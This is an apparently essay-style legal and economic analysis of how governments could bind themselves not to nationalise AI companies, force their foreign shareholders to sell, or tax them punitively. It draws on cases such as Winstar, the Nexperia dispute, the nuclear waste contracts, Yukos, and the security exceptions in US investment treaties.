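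The two governments have since tried to leave the dispute to the companies. In July 2026 they agreed to create favourable conditions for talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). The talks have not gone well. By September, a court in Dongguan had frozen assets worth about $300 million at Wingtech's request (Yicai Global, 2026, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*), and Nexperia's Chinese arm was building its own supply chain.

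In November the Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia's managers. By then, Wingtech's share price had fallen more than 70 percent since the start of the year, as Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported. The officials the court put in charge plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). They deny wanting to split the company, although Wingtech says they proposed separating its Chinese operations.

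A promise that covered only forced sales would not have helped Wingtech, which has lost control of Nexperia without selling any shares or receiving compensation. Wingtech has threatened to seek damages through international arbitration.

### Why a deadline lowers the price

In all four cases the company had technology that a government considered strategic, and officials feared that another state would benefit from it. That state could be a friendly one, since Britain had just fought a war on the same side as the United States. AI companies clearly have technology that governments consider strategic. Most of their current foreign owners come from friendly countries, but relations between states can change while an investor still holds its stake.

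The owners also bargained from a weak position. Suppose a fund's stake in a private AI company is worth $10 billion to the fund and $12 billion to an American buyer. If the fund is free not to sell, it will refuse anything below $10 billion, so the two might split the difference at $11 billion. Now suppose the government orders the fund to sell within 180 days or lose the shares. If only one buyer can raise the money in time, the fund is better off accepting any price above zero than missing the deadline, and splitting the difference gives $6 billion.

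| Fund's situation | Lowest price it would accept | Most the buyer would pay | Price if they split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order to sell | $10 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion |
| Order to sell, one buyer | Almost nothing | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Order to sell, second bidder offers $9 billion | $9 billion | $12 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Order to sell, government guarantees $10 billion | $10 billion | $12 billion | $11 billion |

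The order costs the fund $5 billion, all of which the buyer gains, although nothing about the company has changed. The fund would recover most of that loss if there were a second bidder, and a longer deadline gives one time to emerge. The Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr, for example, had about 13 months to sell after CFIUS objected to its ownership. It sold the app in 2020 for about $608 million, well over twice what it had paid.

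Listed shares are easier to sell, but only in modest amounts. Suppose investors trade $3 billion of Anthropic's shares on a typical day. GIC could sell its $15 billion holding over 180 days, or about 125 trading days, at $120 million a day, which is only 4 percent of the trading. If foreigners owned 10 percent of the company and all had to sell in the same period, they would need to sell $1.2 billion a day, or 40 percent of the trading, and the price would probably fall sharply.

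By contrast, the government was in no hurry to sell General Aniline and held a competitive auction, so the shares probably fetched a reasonable price. But the former owner received little of the money. A promise therefore has to cover who gets the proceeds as well as how the sale will work.

### What the promise would need

The promise would first have to identify the investors it protects. Nobody could list every small shareholder, so the promise might automatically cover anyone with less than 1 percent and require larger investors to register and disclose who controls them. GIC and MGX could register by name. Investors should also know before buying whether funds from rival states can register.

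The commitment would also need ownership limits that the government could not lower for existing shareholders. RCA's 20 percent limit applied to all foreigners combined, and the TikTok law's limit applied to all owners from the four listed countries combined. Bostrom's 20 percent limit applies to each country separately, so investors from three countries could together own 60 percent. The limit should apply only when an investor buys shares. Otherwise, if a company with 1,000 shares bought back 100 of them from other investors, a fund with 100 shares would go from 10 percent to 11.1 percent and might have to sell, even though it had bought nothing.

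A commitment could start by allowing a forced sale for false information or a serious breach of agreed conditions, the two exceptions to the CFIUS safe harbour. The government would probably insist on adding war with the investor's country and proven espionage by the investor. A court should decide whether any of these had happened. The D.C. Circuit can already examine classified evidence in private in CFIUS cases, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to leave the decision to the president.

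A fair-price rule could guarantee foreign owners the average share price over the 90 days before the government first threatened a sale. If a fund had to sell shares worth $15 billion at that price and received only $12 billion, the government would pay the other $3 billion. This would also make officials think harder before ordering a sale. But a fund with a guaranteed price has little reason to bargain with buyers, so an independent broker should run the sale.

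Governments set short deadlines for a sale because they consider the owner dangerous, but most of the danger comes from the owner's votes and access to information, which an investor can give up in a day. The Treasury Department's rules already recognise voting trusts and proxy agreements, under which American citizens exercise a foreign owner's votes in a business with military secrets. A fund could hand its voting rights to an American trustee at once and then have two years to sell its shares. This would suit a fund like GIC, which provides only money, but not an owner like ByteDance, which also supplied TikTok's algorithm.

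Finally, the promise would have to cover every route to the same result, including emergency freezes, new acts of Congress and court-ordered custody of the kind Wingtech faces. If it covered only CFIUS, the United States could keep the promise and still pass a law to force an AI company's foreign owners to sell, as it did with ByteDance.

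## Can US law bind a later government?

No ordinary US law can stop a later Congress from taking an AI company's shares, because that Congress can repeal it. But the government can sign a contract that obliges it to pay damages if Congress changes the law. Bostrom wants expropriation to be as legally difficult and costly as possible. Such a contract could make it much more costly but would add little legal difficulty.

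### Six forms of promise

A president can promise in a speech not to seize AI companies and change course the next day. An executive order, which is a written instruction to federal agencies, is only slightly more binding. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Most executive orders also state that they give no one rights to enforce in court.

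A constitutional amendment would be the firmest promise, but it would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. The states have finished ratifying only one amendment since 1971, and Congress had proposed that one in 1789. They seem very unlikely to ratify one that protects foreign shareholders in AI companies.

The table ranks the six forms from weakest to strongest.

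| Form | Who can undo it | What foreign owners would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The president, at any time | Nothing they can enforce |
| Executive order | Any later president, by signing another order, or Congress | Usually nothing |
| Statute | A later Congress and president | Only the Takings Clause |
| Treaty | Congress, by passing a later statute, or in practice the president, by withdrawing | A claim by their own government under international law, and sometimes arbitration |
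| Contract | Congress or an agency can break it, but the government still owes damages | Money |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of Congress and 38 states | A court order blocking the seizure |

A treaty is a stronger commitment than a statute because other countries can hold the United States to it. But it is easier to undo in one respect, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. When President Carter did so with a defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether he had the power to withdraw.

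### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

Suppose Congress passed a law in 2027 that barred the government from forcing foreign shareholders to sell, and required a two-thirds vote for repeal. In 2035, a simple majority could still pass a law ordering the sales. If the president signed it, the courts would apply the newer law.

In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), a Supreme Court case about failing savings banks, Justice David Souter traced this principle to the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1765 that an act of Parliament could not limit later Parliaments because each had the same absolute authority as the one before. American courts accept this for ordinary legislation. In 1890 Congress set aside Rock Creek Park in Washington as a public park in perpetuity, and nearby landowners had to pay towards it because it would raise the value of their land. When a later Congress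 allowed a fire station in the park, some of the landowners sued. They lost in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), where the Court wrote that the will of one Congress "does not impose itself upon those to follow in succeeding years".

A legislature has less freedom to take back what it has already granted. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court stopped Georgia from cancelling land grants made by an earlier legislature. Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature can repeal its predecessor's general laws, but held that it could not undo grants already made under them. He relied partly on the Constitution's ban on states impairing contracts, which does not cover the federal government. The federal government can also create rights that later Congresses must respect, although Justice Souter called the extent of this power "somewhat obscure".

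The government may owe very little even when it has clearly broken such a promise. During the First World War, it sold bonds that it promised to repay in gold coin of a fixed value. Congress cancelled such promises in 1933, and the dollar then lost much of its value in gold. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel the promise in the government's own bonds, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown that the dollars he received would buy less than before.

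### Later statutes override earlier treaties

The Constitution puts treaties and federal statutes on the same level, so a US court applies the newer one when a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty, meaning one that judges can apply without a further act of Congress. Any other treaty takes effect in US courts through an ordinary statute, which Congress can repeal.

In the leading case, *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of Dominican sugar sued to recover $21,936 in customs duties and lost in the Supreme Court. The customs collector had charged them the duties on sugar shipped to New York in August 1882. In an 1867 treaty, the United States had promised not to charge higher duties on Dominican goods than on the same goods from other countries, but sugar from Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, was entering duty-free under a separate treaty.

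The Court thought the Dominican treaty had never covered special deals like Hawaii's. It added that the importers would have lost anyway, because Congress had passed the tariff law after the treaty. Justice Stephen Field wrote that judges could not consider whether the United States had been justified in departing from a treaty. A country with a grievance had to complain to the executive branch or take its own measures.

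Suppose the United States promised Singapore in a treaty that GIC could keep its Anthropic shares, and Congress later ordered all foreign shareholders to sell. American judges would try to interpret the statute consistently with the treaty, but if its wording clearly ruled that out, they would apply the statute and GIC would lose in court. The United States would still have broken the treaty, because under international law a country's own legislation does not excuse a breach. Singapore could demand compensation or retaliate.

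### The savings banks that won damages

A contract is the strongest promise the US government can realistically make, and *Winstar* shows how one can survive a change in the law. The case concerned thrifts, savings banks that mainly made home loans. Many held fixed-rate mortgages from years when interest rates were low. When rates rose in the late 1970s and early 1980s, they had to pay depositors more than these mortgages earned, and about 435 thrifts failed between 1981 and 1983. In 1985, the federal agency that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion in reserves, but closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion.

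Regulators therefore encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. Few buyers wanted a business that owed more than it owned, so regulators offered favourable accounting terms. A buyer could treat the gap between a failing thrift's debts and its assets as an asset, called supervisory goodwill. It could count this goodwill towards the capital the law required it to hold, and write it off over decades.

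Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981. It took over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. If the goodwill had not counted as an asset, the combined business would have been insolvent by about $460 million from the start, but regulators let Glendale write off the goodwill over 40 years. They gave Winstar Corporation, which investors formed to buy a small Minnesota thrift, 35 years to write off its goodwill, and gave Statesman 25 years when it took over four thrifts in Florida and Iowa.

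In 1989, to clean up the industry, Congress passed a law that stopped thrifts from counting this goodwill as capital. Regulators seized and liquidated Winstar's and Statesman's thrifts because they no longer met the capital requirements. Glendale survived by raising private money. All three companies sued for breach of contract, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two.

The companies argued only that the government had agreed to bear the cost if the rules changed, and did not ask the courts to exempt them from the 1989 law. Souter explained this using Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of a person who promises that it will rain tomorrow. The person can't make it rain but can agree to pay if it doesn't. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the rules, but they could make the government liable for the resulting losses. Souter also warned that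 if the government could escape its contracts by passing regulatory laws, others would trust it less and charge it more.

Glendale waited much longer for its money. A trial court awarded it $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court rejected that calculation. The final award was $381 million, which the appeals court upheld in 2004, 15 years after Congress broke the promise.

### When the government owes nothing

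The government's main defence in *Winstar* was an old rule that a government gives up a sovereign power, such as the power to tax, only in unmistakable terms. The Jicarilla Apache Tribe in New Mexico, for example, leased land to oil companies in return for royalties, and later taxed the oil as well. The Supreme Court allowed the tax in 1982 because the leases did not mention the tribe's power to tax.

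Souter and three other justices thought the rule did not protect the government in *Winstar*, because paying damages would leave Congress free to regulate thrifts. Three more justices thought the rule applied but that the regulators' promise was clear enough to satisfy it. Neither group was a majority, so it is safest to write any AI contract in unmistakable terms.

This matters most for promises about tax. Souter's example of a contract that must satisfy the rule was a tax exemption, and refunding a tax has the same effect as never collecting it. A promise to refund punitive taxes on AI companies would therefore have to mention the power to tax explicitly.

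A promise never to nationalise might not bind a later government, even if it is explicit. In 1848 the Supreme Court held that a state cannot contract away its power to take property for public use, and the federal government could argue that the same rule applies to it. By Souter's reasoning, though, the government could still agree to pay extra if it used that power.

The government also has a defence when a general public measure happens to disrupt one of its contracts. Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. Another federal agency, which was running the railways, then banned silk from freight trains. By the time the silk arrived, its price had fallen, and Horowitz sued for the loss. The Supreme Court refused to award damages in 1925, reasoning that a private seller would not have been liable for a delay caused by such a ban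 either.

This defence failed in *Winstar*. Three justices thought the 1989 law was not general enough, because Congress had known that the law would release the government from many of its own contracts. Those three and a fourth justice also held that the contracts had put the risk of new rules on the government. A wartime ban on training large AI models might well count as a general measure, but a law cancelling foreign shareholders' contracts would not. An AI contract should specify which general measures would still oblige the government to pay.

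An official who signs such a contract needs authority to commit the money. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees to promise payments that Congress has not funded. In the 1960s the government used the Defense Production Act to have chemical companies make Agent Orange, a plant killer that it sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over their health problems, and the companies settled in 1984 for $180 million. Two of them, Hercules and Thompson, together paid about $22 million of this and more than $9 million in legal costs, and asked the government to reimburse them.

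In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to two, to make the government reimburse Agent Orange manufacturers for the cost of settling veterans' lawsuits. The contracts contained no written promise to cover these costs. The Court would not infer one, partly because the Anti-Deficiency Act made it unlikely that an official would have agreed to unlimited liability.

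Compensation for AI investors could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, so no official could safely promise it without an act of Congress. Congress has authorised guarantees before, as in 1978, when it let the thrifts' insurer guarantee buyers of failing thrifts against losses from the takeovers. That authority is one reason the promises in *Winstar* were binding.

When a court orders the government to pay damages, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit, so Congress does not have to approve each payment. The fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, roughly half of it for breach of contract, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026). Buying out all of Anthropic's shareholders at the listing valuation would cost about 25 times that $60 billion. Congress could change the law to stop such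 a payment, and a court could not take the money from the Treasury without an appropriation.

### What the nuclear waste contracts bought

Under a law passed in 1982, the Department of Energy signed contracts with the companies that own nuclear power stations. In return for fees, the department promised to start taking away their used fuel by 31 January 1998. The department has never had anywhere to put the fuel. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, but the state fought the plan and the Obama administration abandoned it.

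By 30 September 2025 the government had paid $12.2 billion in damages for the delay, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025). About $8.9 billion of this went to companies that had settled and $3.3 billion to companies that had won in court. The department expects to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, depending partly on how long the reactors keep running.

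Lack of money does not explain the failure, because the fund that holds the companies' fees had about $51 billion invested in Treasury securities in 2025. The damages come from the Judgment Fund, not the Department of Energy's budget, so the department's officials have less reason to hurry. Officials who seized an AI company could similarly leave the bill to a later administration.

The power companies can spend their damages on storing the fuel themselves, which is close to what they needed. Damages would do less for a foreign state that bought AI shares to gain influence over the technology. The Court of Federal Claims can generally award only money for breach of contract, so it could not order the government to return the shares.

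### What an AI contract might pay

A contract with AI investors would need an act of Congress authorising it and allowing the government to take on the full liability. The company should also give the government something valuable in return, such as access for safety inspectors, so that a court would treat the deal as a contract rather than a statement of policy. Foreign investors would have to sign it too. In *Glass v. United States* (2001), a federal appeals court held that some thrift shareholders could not sue over their thrifts' agreements with regulators, because those agreements were not meant to benefit them directly.

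The government already owes roughly the market price if it takes shares, so promising only that price in a contract would add little. The government could instead promise 25 percent more than the 90-day average price suggested earlier for forced sales. For tax, it could use the earlier ceiling of 36 percent, which is 15 percentage points above the ordinary rate. The table shows what the government would then pay an investor like GIC that owned 1 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

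| Broken promise | Example | What the investor would receive |
|---|---|---|
| No nationalisation | The government takes every share | $18.75 billion: the $15 billion value plus 25 percent |
| No forced divestment | The investor has to sell and gets only $12 billion | $6.75 billion on top of the sale price: the $3 billion shortfall plus 25 percent of $15 billion |
| No punitive tax | Congress taxes $100 billion of AI profits at 70 percent instead of 36 percent | $340 million a year: 1 percent of the extra $34 billion in tax |

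These payments could change the government's incentives. In the earlier example, a government gained $350 billion by taking foreigners' 20 percent of a company without payment. Under the contract it would have to pay them $437.5 billion, so it would lose $87.5 billion. That would deter a government that wanted only money, but not one that thought control was worth more than $87.5 billion, as a government might well think in the middle of a military crisis.

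A high premium might lead investors to hope for a seizure. In the earlier example of a share worth $25, a 2 percent yearly chance of seizure with a 25 percent premium would raise its value to about $28.60. The company's owners would then have less reason to stay on good terms with the government. A premium of 5 or 10 percent would reduce this problem but also deter the government less.

The contract should also provide for interest, because the Court of Federal Claims cannot normally add interest to contract damages unless the contract or a statute allows it. An investor owed $15 billion who waited 15 years for payment, as long as Glendale did, would lose about $12 billion in interest at 4 percent a year.

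### Britain and China

British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so investors there depend even more on the restraint of later governments. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the government owed compensation. Before any court had settled the amount, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the right to compensation for such wartime destruction, including in past wars. The act also required courts to dismiss claims already under way, so the company could not collect the compensation.

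The US Army destroyed American-owned oil depots in Manila in 1941 for the same reason. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), a very similar case, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause did not require the government to pay for them. But if the owners had won, Congress could not have cancelled their constitutional right to payment with an ordinary statute, as Parliament cancelled Burmah Oil's right.

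A contract may also give less protection in Britain. During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave Britain again if it brought approved cargo. They then refused to let it leave. The owners sued for damages but lost in 1921, when the judge held that a government cannot use a contract to limit its future freedom to act in matters of state. Later judges have criticised the ruling, and it does not cover ordinary commercial contracts. But a promise about a strategic AI company looks more like the assurance to the shipowners than an ordinary commercial contract.

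Britain has since accepted some outside limits through the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property, but these limits are loose. When the government nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, an independent valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing without state support, so the shareholders received nothing. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint in 2012.

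In Article 20 of its Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, China promises not to expropriate foreign investments. The article allows an exception in "special circumstances" when the public interest requires it, with timely, fair and reasonable compensation. The law does not define special circumstances. A 1986 law on foreign-owned companies contained almost the same promise and exception.

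The National People's Congress, China's legislature, can amend the law at any time, and Chinese courts cannot strike down its acts. The Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts, so an investor could not count on either to resist a seizure that the leadership wanted. Another article requires local governments to keep their contracts with foreign investors, or compensate them if the public interest demands a change. This resembles the rule in *Winstar*, but the article does not mention the central government, which would be the most likely to seize an AI company.

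Many foreigners who invest in Chinese technology companies do not directly own the underlying businesses. Foreign shareholders in Alibaba, which makes the Qwen AI models, own part of a company in the Cayman Islands. Where China restricts foreign ownership, that company relies on contracts with Chinese-owned firms that hold the licences. The Foreign Investment Law does not mention these arrangements, so it is unclear whether Article 20 protects them.

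Regulation can also destroy the value of an investment without breaking the promise. In July 2021 China banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects and barred foreigners from investing in companies that provided it. Shares in TAL Education, a large tutoring company listed in New York, fell about 70 percent in a day when news of the plan got out. The government took no shares, so the investors had little hope of compensation under Article 20.

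## What protection do existing investment treaties give?

An investor who relies on a country's own laws has to sue in its courts, and its legislature can later change those laws. An investment treaty can let the investor avoid both problems. It is an agreement in which states promise to protect each other's investors. Most such treaties let an investor bring a claim against the government before an independent tribunal, a procedure called investor–state arbitration. The United States has dozens of these treaties, but very few of the foreign funds that own shares in American AI companies can use one.

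Singapore's GIC is an exception, so its position shows about the best protection that existing treaties give. Suppose Congress took every share in Anthropic and paid $50 for each, when they had been trading at $83. GIC's $15 billion holding would be about 180 million shares, so GIC would receive about $9 billion, $6 billion less than the shares had been worth.

### Which investors have a treaty

UNCTAD's *United States of America*, a list of American agreements kept by the UN's trade and development body, shows 39 investment treaties in force. Most are with developing or formerly communist countries, where American companies wanted protection, and the newest dates from 2008. Some trade agreements also have an investment chapter that works like an investment treaty. Before either existed, the United States signed friendship treaties, some of which protect foreigners' property.

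| Country | Investment treaty with the US | Trade agreement with investment rules | Older friendship treaty | Can its investors take the US to arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | No | No, only a framework for talks | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No, only a framework for talks | Provisional agreement of 1933 | No |
| Qatar | No | No, only a framework for talks | No | No |
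| Singapore | No | Yes, since 2004 | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | No | 1953 | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes, since 2012 | 1956 | Yes |
| Norway | No | No | 1928 | No |
| Britain | No | No | 1815, mainly on trade | No |
| Canada | No | Yes, since 2020 | No | No |
| China | No | No | No | No |

Under NAFTA, Canadian investors could bring arbitration claims against the United States. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, "curtails" investors' access to arbitration, according to *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2022). It allowed Canadians to bring claims only about investments that predated it, and only until the middle of 2023. The Canadian pipeline company TC Energy claimed $15 billion after President Biden revoked the permit for its Keystone XL pipeline in January 2021. A tribunal dismissed the case in 2024 because Biden had revoked the permit after NAFTA ended.

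A friendship treaty usually leaves the investor's government to bring the claim. SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, would have to persuade Japan to go to the International Court of Justice if the United States seized OpenAI. That can take a long time. In 1968 the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory belonging to an Italian subsidiary of the American company Raytheon. The US government sued Italy over the requisition under a friendship treaty in 1987 and lost in 1989.

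A Gulf fund might try to use another country's treaty. UNCTAD lists a US investment treaty with Bahrain and a US trade agreement with Oman that has an investment chapter, so Abu Dhabi's MGX could hold its Anthropic shares through a company in one of those countries. But American treaties generally let the government refuse protection to a foreign-owned company that does no substantial business in the country where it is registered. The fund would also have to move its shares before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011 to challenge Australia's plain packaging law for cigarettes, and a tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse.

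A new treaty with the UAE would solve the problem properly, but it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative.

### What recent AI agreements add

The United States has signed several agreements on AI with these countries since late 2025, and none is known to give investors a right to sue. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and energy, with six other countries including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Pax Silica had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and object that it leaves out Canada.

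At a Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 economies also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They promised to "endeavor to facilitate cross-border venture capital flows". The statement supports policies that promote investment but does not mention expropriation, compensation or arbitration.

In November 2026 the UAE, Qatar and seven other partners signed a further declaration with the United States in San Francisco. The declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need safeguarding, and proposes five working groups, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It could even slightly weaken a Gulf fund's position, because a US official who wanted to remove the fund from an AI company could point out that the fund's own government had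 agreed that the technology was sensitive.

Saudi Arabia's deals with the United States of November 2025 are no stronger. The two governments agreed to work on "improving the investment environment" through their existing framework for talks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Japan and South Korea promised that year to invest $550 billion and $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, but in memorandums that are not legally binding.

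### How GIC would bring a claim

American officials negotiate investment treaties from a template last revised in 2012, which is the best guide to what a new treaty would contain. No treaty based on the 2012 template is in force, but GIC has similar rights under the Singapore agreement.

Shares clearly qualify for protection. The model treaty covers every asset with the characteristics of an investment, such as putting in money and taking a risk, and lists "shares, stock, and other forms of equity participation" as examples. It sets no minimum shareholding. Mason, an American fund, owned only about 2 percent of the construction company Samsung C&T when South Korean officials pressed the state pension fund to vote for a merger that hurt Samsung C&T's other shareholders. Mason sued under the US–South Korea trade agreement, and in 2024 a tribunal awarded it about $32 million.

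State-owned funds can qualify too, because the model's definition of an investor includes governments and state enterprises. But many claims go to the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, which hears disputes between a state and a foreign investor but not between two states. A state-owned company can use ICSID only if it acts as a commercial investor rather than as its government's agent. The US government could argue that GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, is such an agent. GIC could avoid this argument by choosing arbitration under the UN's rules, which have no such restriction.

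Under the model, GIC would have to give 90 days' notice, wait until six months after the seizure, and file within three years of learning of its loss. Each side would appoint one arbitrator, and the two sides would agree on a third. If they could not agree, ICSID's secretary-general would choose.

GIC would also have to give up its right to seek damages over the same measure in American courts. The Takings Clause already entitles a foreign owner to roughly the market price when the government takes its shares, so arbitration is more useful when American law would give GIC nothing.

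### Nationalisation and indirect expropriation

Under the model treaty, a government may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, with due process, and on payment of "prompt, adequate, and effective compensation". The payment must equal the investment's market value immediately before the seizure, ignoring any fall caused by news of the plan. GIC's claim for the missing $6 billion would therefore be strong. At 4 percent annual interest, it would be worth about $7.3 billion after five years.

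The model also covers indirect expropriation, which leaves the owner with legal title but little value or control. The factors a tribunal has to weigh include almost the same three that American courts weigh under the *Penn Central* test. One is the investor's "distinct, reasonable investment-backed expectations". The similarity is deliberate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), Congress has told negotiators not to give foreign investors "greater substantive rights" than American investors have at home.

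Under the model, a fall in an investment's value does not by itself count as expropriation. A non-discriminatory regulation that aims to protect public welfare, such as health or safety, does not count either, except in rare circumstances. If the government halted Anthropic's newest models under a safety rule that applied to every developer, and the company's share price fell by half, GIC would almost certainly lose an expropriation claim.

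*Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009) shows how much an investor has to lose before a claim succeeds. Glamis, a Canadian company, planned an open-pit gold mine in the California desert, and California then required such mines to refill their pits. Glamis said this made the project worthless. The tribunal calculated that it was still worth more than $20 million and rejected the claim.

Seizing only the two Anthropic shares that carry control would also be hard to challenge. GIC owns neither of them, and under the model its challenge would fail unless the government had interfered with a property right in GIC's own investment. GIC would keep its Class A shares, with the same votes and claim on profits. It could argue that the new controllers had made those shares nearly worthless, but probably only after that had happened.

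A public promise by the US government could improve the fund's chances. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company claimed $970 million after California banned a petrol additive made with its methanol. The tribunal held that a fair, non-discriminatory regulation does not normally require compensation unless the government had specifically committed to the investor not to impose such a regulation. Bostrom's pledges might count as such a commitment even if no American court would enforce them, provided the government worded them precisely and made them to the investors before they invested.

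Investors can also claim for unfair treatment that falls short of expropriation. Under the model, states promise "fair and equitable treatment", but only the minimum that customary international law requires of every state. The *Glamis* tribunal thought that a government had to do something egregious and shocking to fall below this minimum. Mason's victory shows that investors can sometimes meet such a standard. GIC might argue that blacklisting Anthropic as a punishment for criticism, which Judge Lin found had happened in 2026, was bad enough. The United States would answer that the injury was to Anthropic and that shareholders can't claim for a loss that merely reflects the company's, a point on which tribunals have disagreed.

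### Punitive taxes

Under the model, an investor can't claim that a tax was unfair or discriminated against foreigners, only that it amounted to expropriation or broke one of the rules against imposing certain conditions on investors. Before arbitration over expropriation, the investor must ask both countries' tax authorities whether the tax expropriates the investment. If they agree within 180 days that it does not, the expropriation claim cannot go ahead. The US Treasury could not block GIC's claim by itself, because Singapore would also have to agree.

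Proving that a tax is an expropriation is much harder. In 2006 Ecuador began taking half of the extra revenue that oil companies earned when the price rose above a reference level, and in 2007 raised this to 99 percent. The American company Burlington sued under a US treaty with similar limits on tax claims. In 2012 the tribunal decided that even the 99 percent levy was not an expropriation, because it had not destroyed the value of Burlington's investment as a whole. Burlington won only because Ecuador later took over the oil fields. A French company, Perenco, challenged the same levy under France's treaty, which let it complain of unfair treatment, and in 2014 a tribunal found that the 99 percent rate broke that treaty.

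A 70 percent tax on AI profits would therefore probably survive a claim under the American model. So would Section 899, the dropped tax on foreign investors, because a shareholder who paid 35 percent of each dividend instead of 15 percent would still have most of the investment. The Sanders bill is a closer case because, although halving every stake is a smaller loss than tribunals usually require, an investor could argue that a tax collected in voting shares amounted to directly taking part of the company.

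Tribunals sometimes reject a government's description of its own actions. In the mid-2000s, Russia destroyed Yukos, once its largest private oil producer, largely through tax. It had first arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the company's main owner and a critic of the Kremlin. The authorities then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and penalties, seized the company's assets and auctioned its main oil-producing business, which soon passed to the state company Rosneft. Yukos then went bankrupt.

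Three Yukos shareholders brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which excludes most tax measures. In 2014 the tribunal held that the exclusion protected only genuine taxation, and that Russia's real aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, after cutting the damages by a quarter because Yukos had partly brought the tax demands on itself by abusing low-tax regions. The case would be more useful to a fund if officials invented tax debts to ruin one company than if Congress openly debated an AI tax and applied it to the whole industry.

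### Forced sales and the essential-security exception

Suppose Congress ordered only foreign shareholders to sell, and GIC got $12 billion for its $15 billion stake. A treaty ought to help most here, because American law does not guarantee a fair price. The model treaty requires each government to treat the other country's investors at least as well as its own "in like circumstances", including when they sell. An order that spared every American shareholder would appear to break this rule. The American government might reply that a foreign state's fund is not in the same circumstances as an American pension fund, but it would have trouble saying that about a small private investor from Singapore.

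The United States would have a much simpler defence. Under the model's essential-security exception, nothing in the treaty stops a government from applying measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The words "it considers" make the exception self-judging, meaning the government itself decides whether a measure is necessary. At most, a tribunal might check whether the government acted in good faith.

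The US trade agreement with South Korea removes even that check. Under a footnote, if a government invokes the essential security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". The US agreement with Colombia contains the same footnote, and Colombia relied on it against American investors in a luxury property development near Medellín, which prosecutors had seized over alleged links to drug trafficking. In 2024 the tribunal accepted Colombia's defence and dismissed the claim. If a government can invoke essential security over a property development, the United States could easily do so over a leading AI company.

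Some older treaties have narrower security exceptions. Japan's 1953 friendship treaty with the United States has an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security, without the words "it considers". In 1986, the International Court of Justice decided under a similar treaty between the United States and Nicaragua that judges could decide for themselves whether a measure was necessary. So Japan's government has a claim that the United States would find harder to dismiss, although SoftBank has no claim of its own.

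The exception covers the whole of the model treaty, so it could also defeat a claim over outright nationalisation. GIC might argue that the exception permits the seizure but does not excuse the government from paying. In 2021 a tribunal accepted a similar argument about an environmental exception, in a Canadian mining company's case against Colombia. But that exception was not self-judging, and GIC could hardly rely on a tribunal to accept the argument for one that is. The Takings Clause has no such general exception, so for a straightforward seizure GIC would do better in the Court of Federal Claims than before a tribunal.

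| Promise | What a treaty like the model adds | What would usually defeat a claim |
|---|---|---|
| No nationalisation | Market value and a tribunal outside US control | The security exception |
| No punitive tax | A claim if the tax destroys almost all the value | The limits on tax claims |
| No forced divestment | A claim that the order discriminates against foreigners | The security exception |

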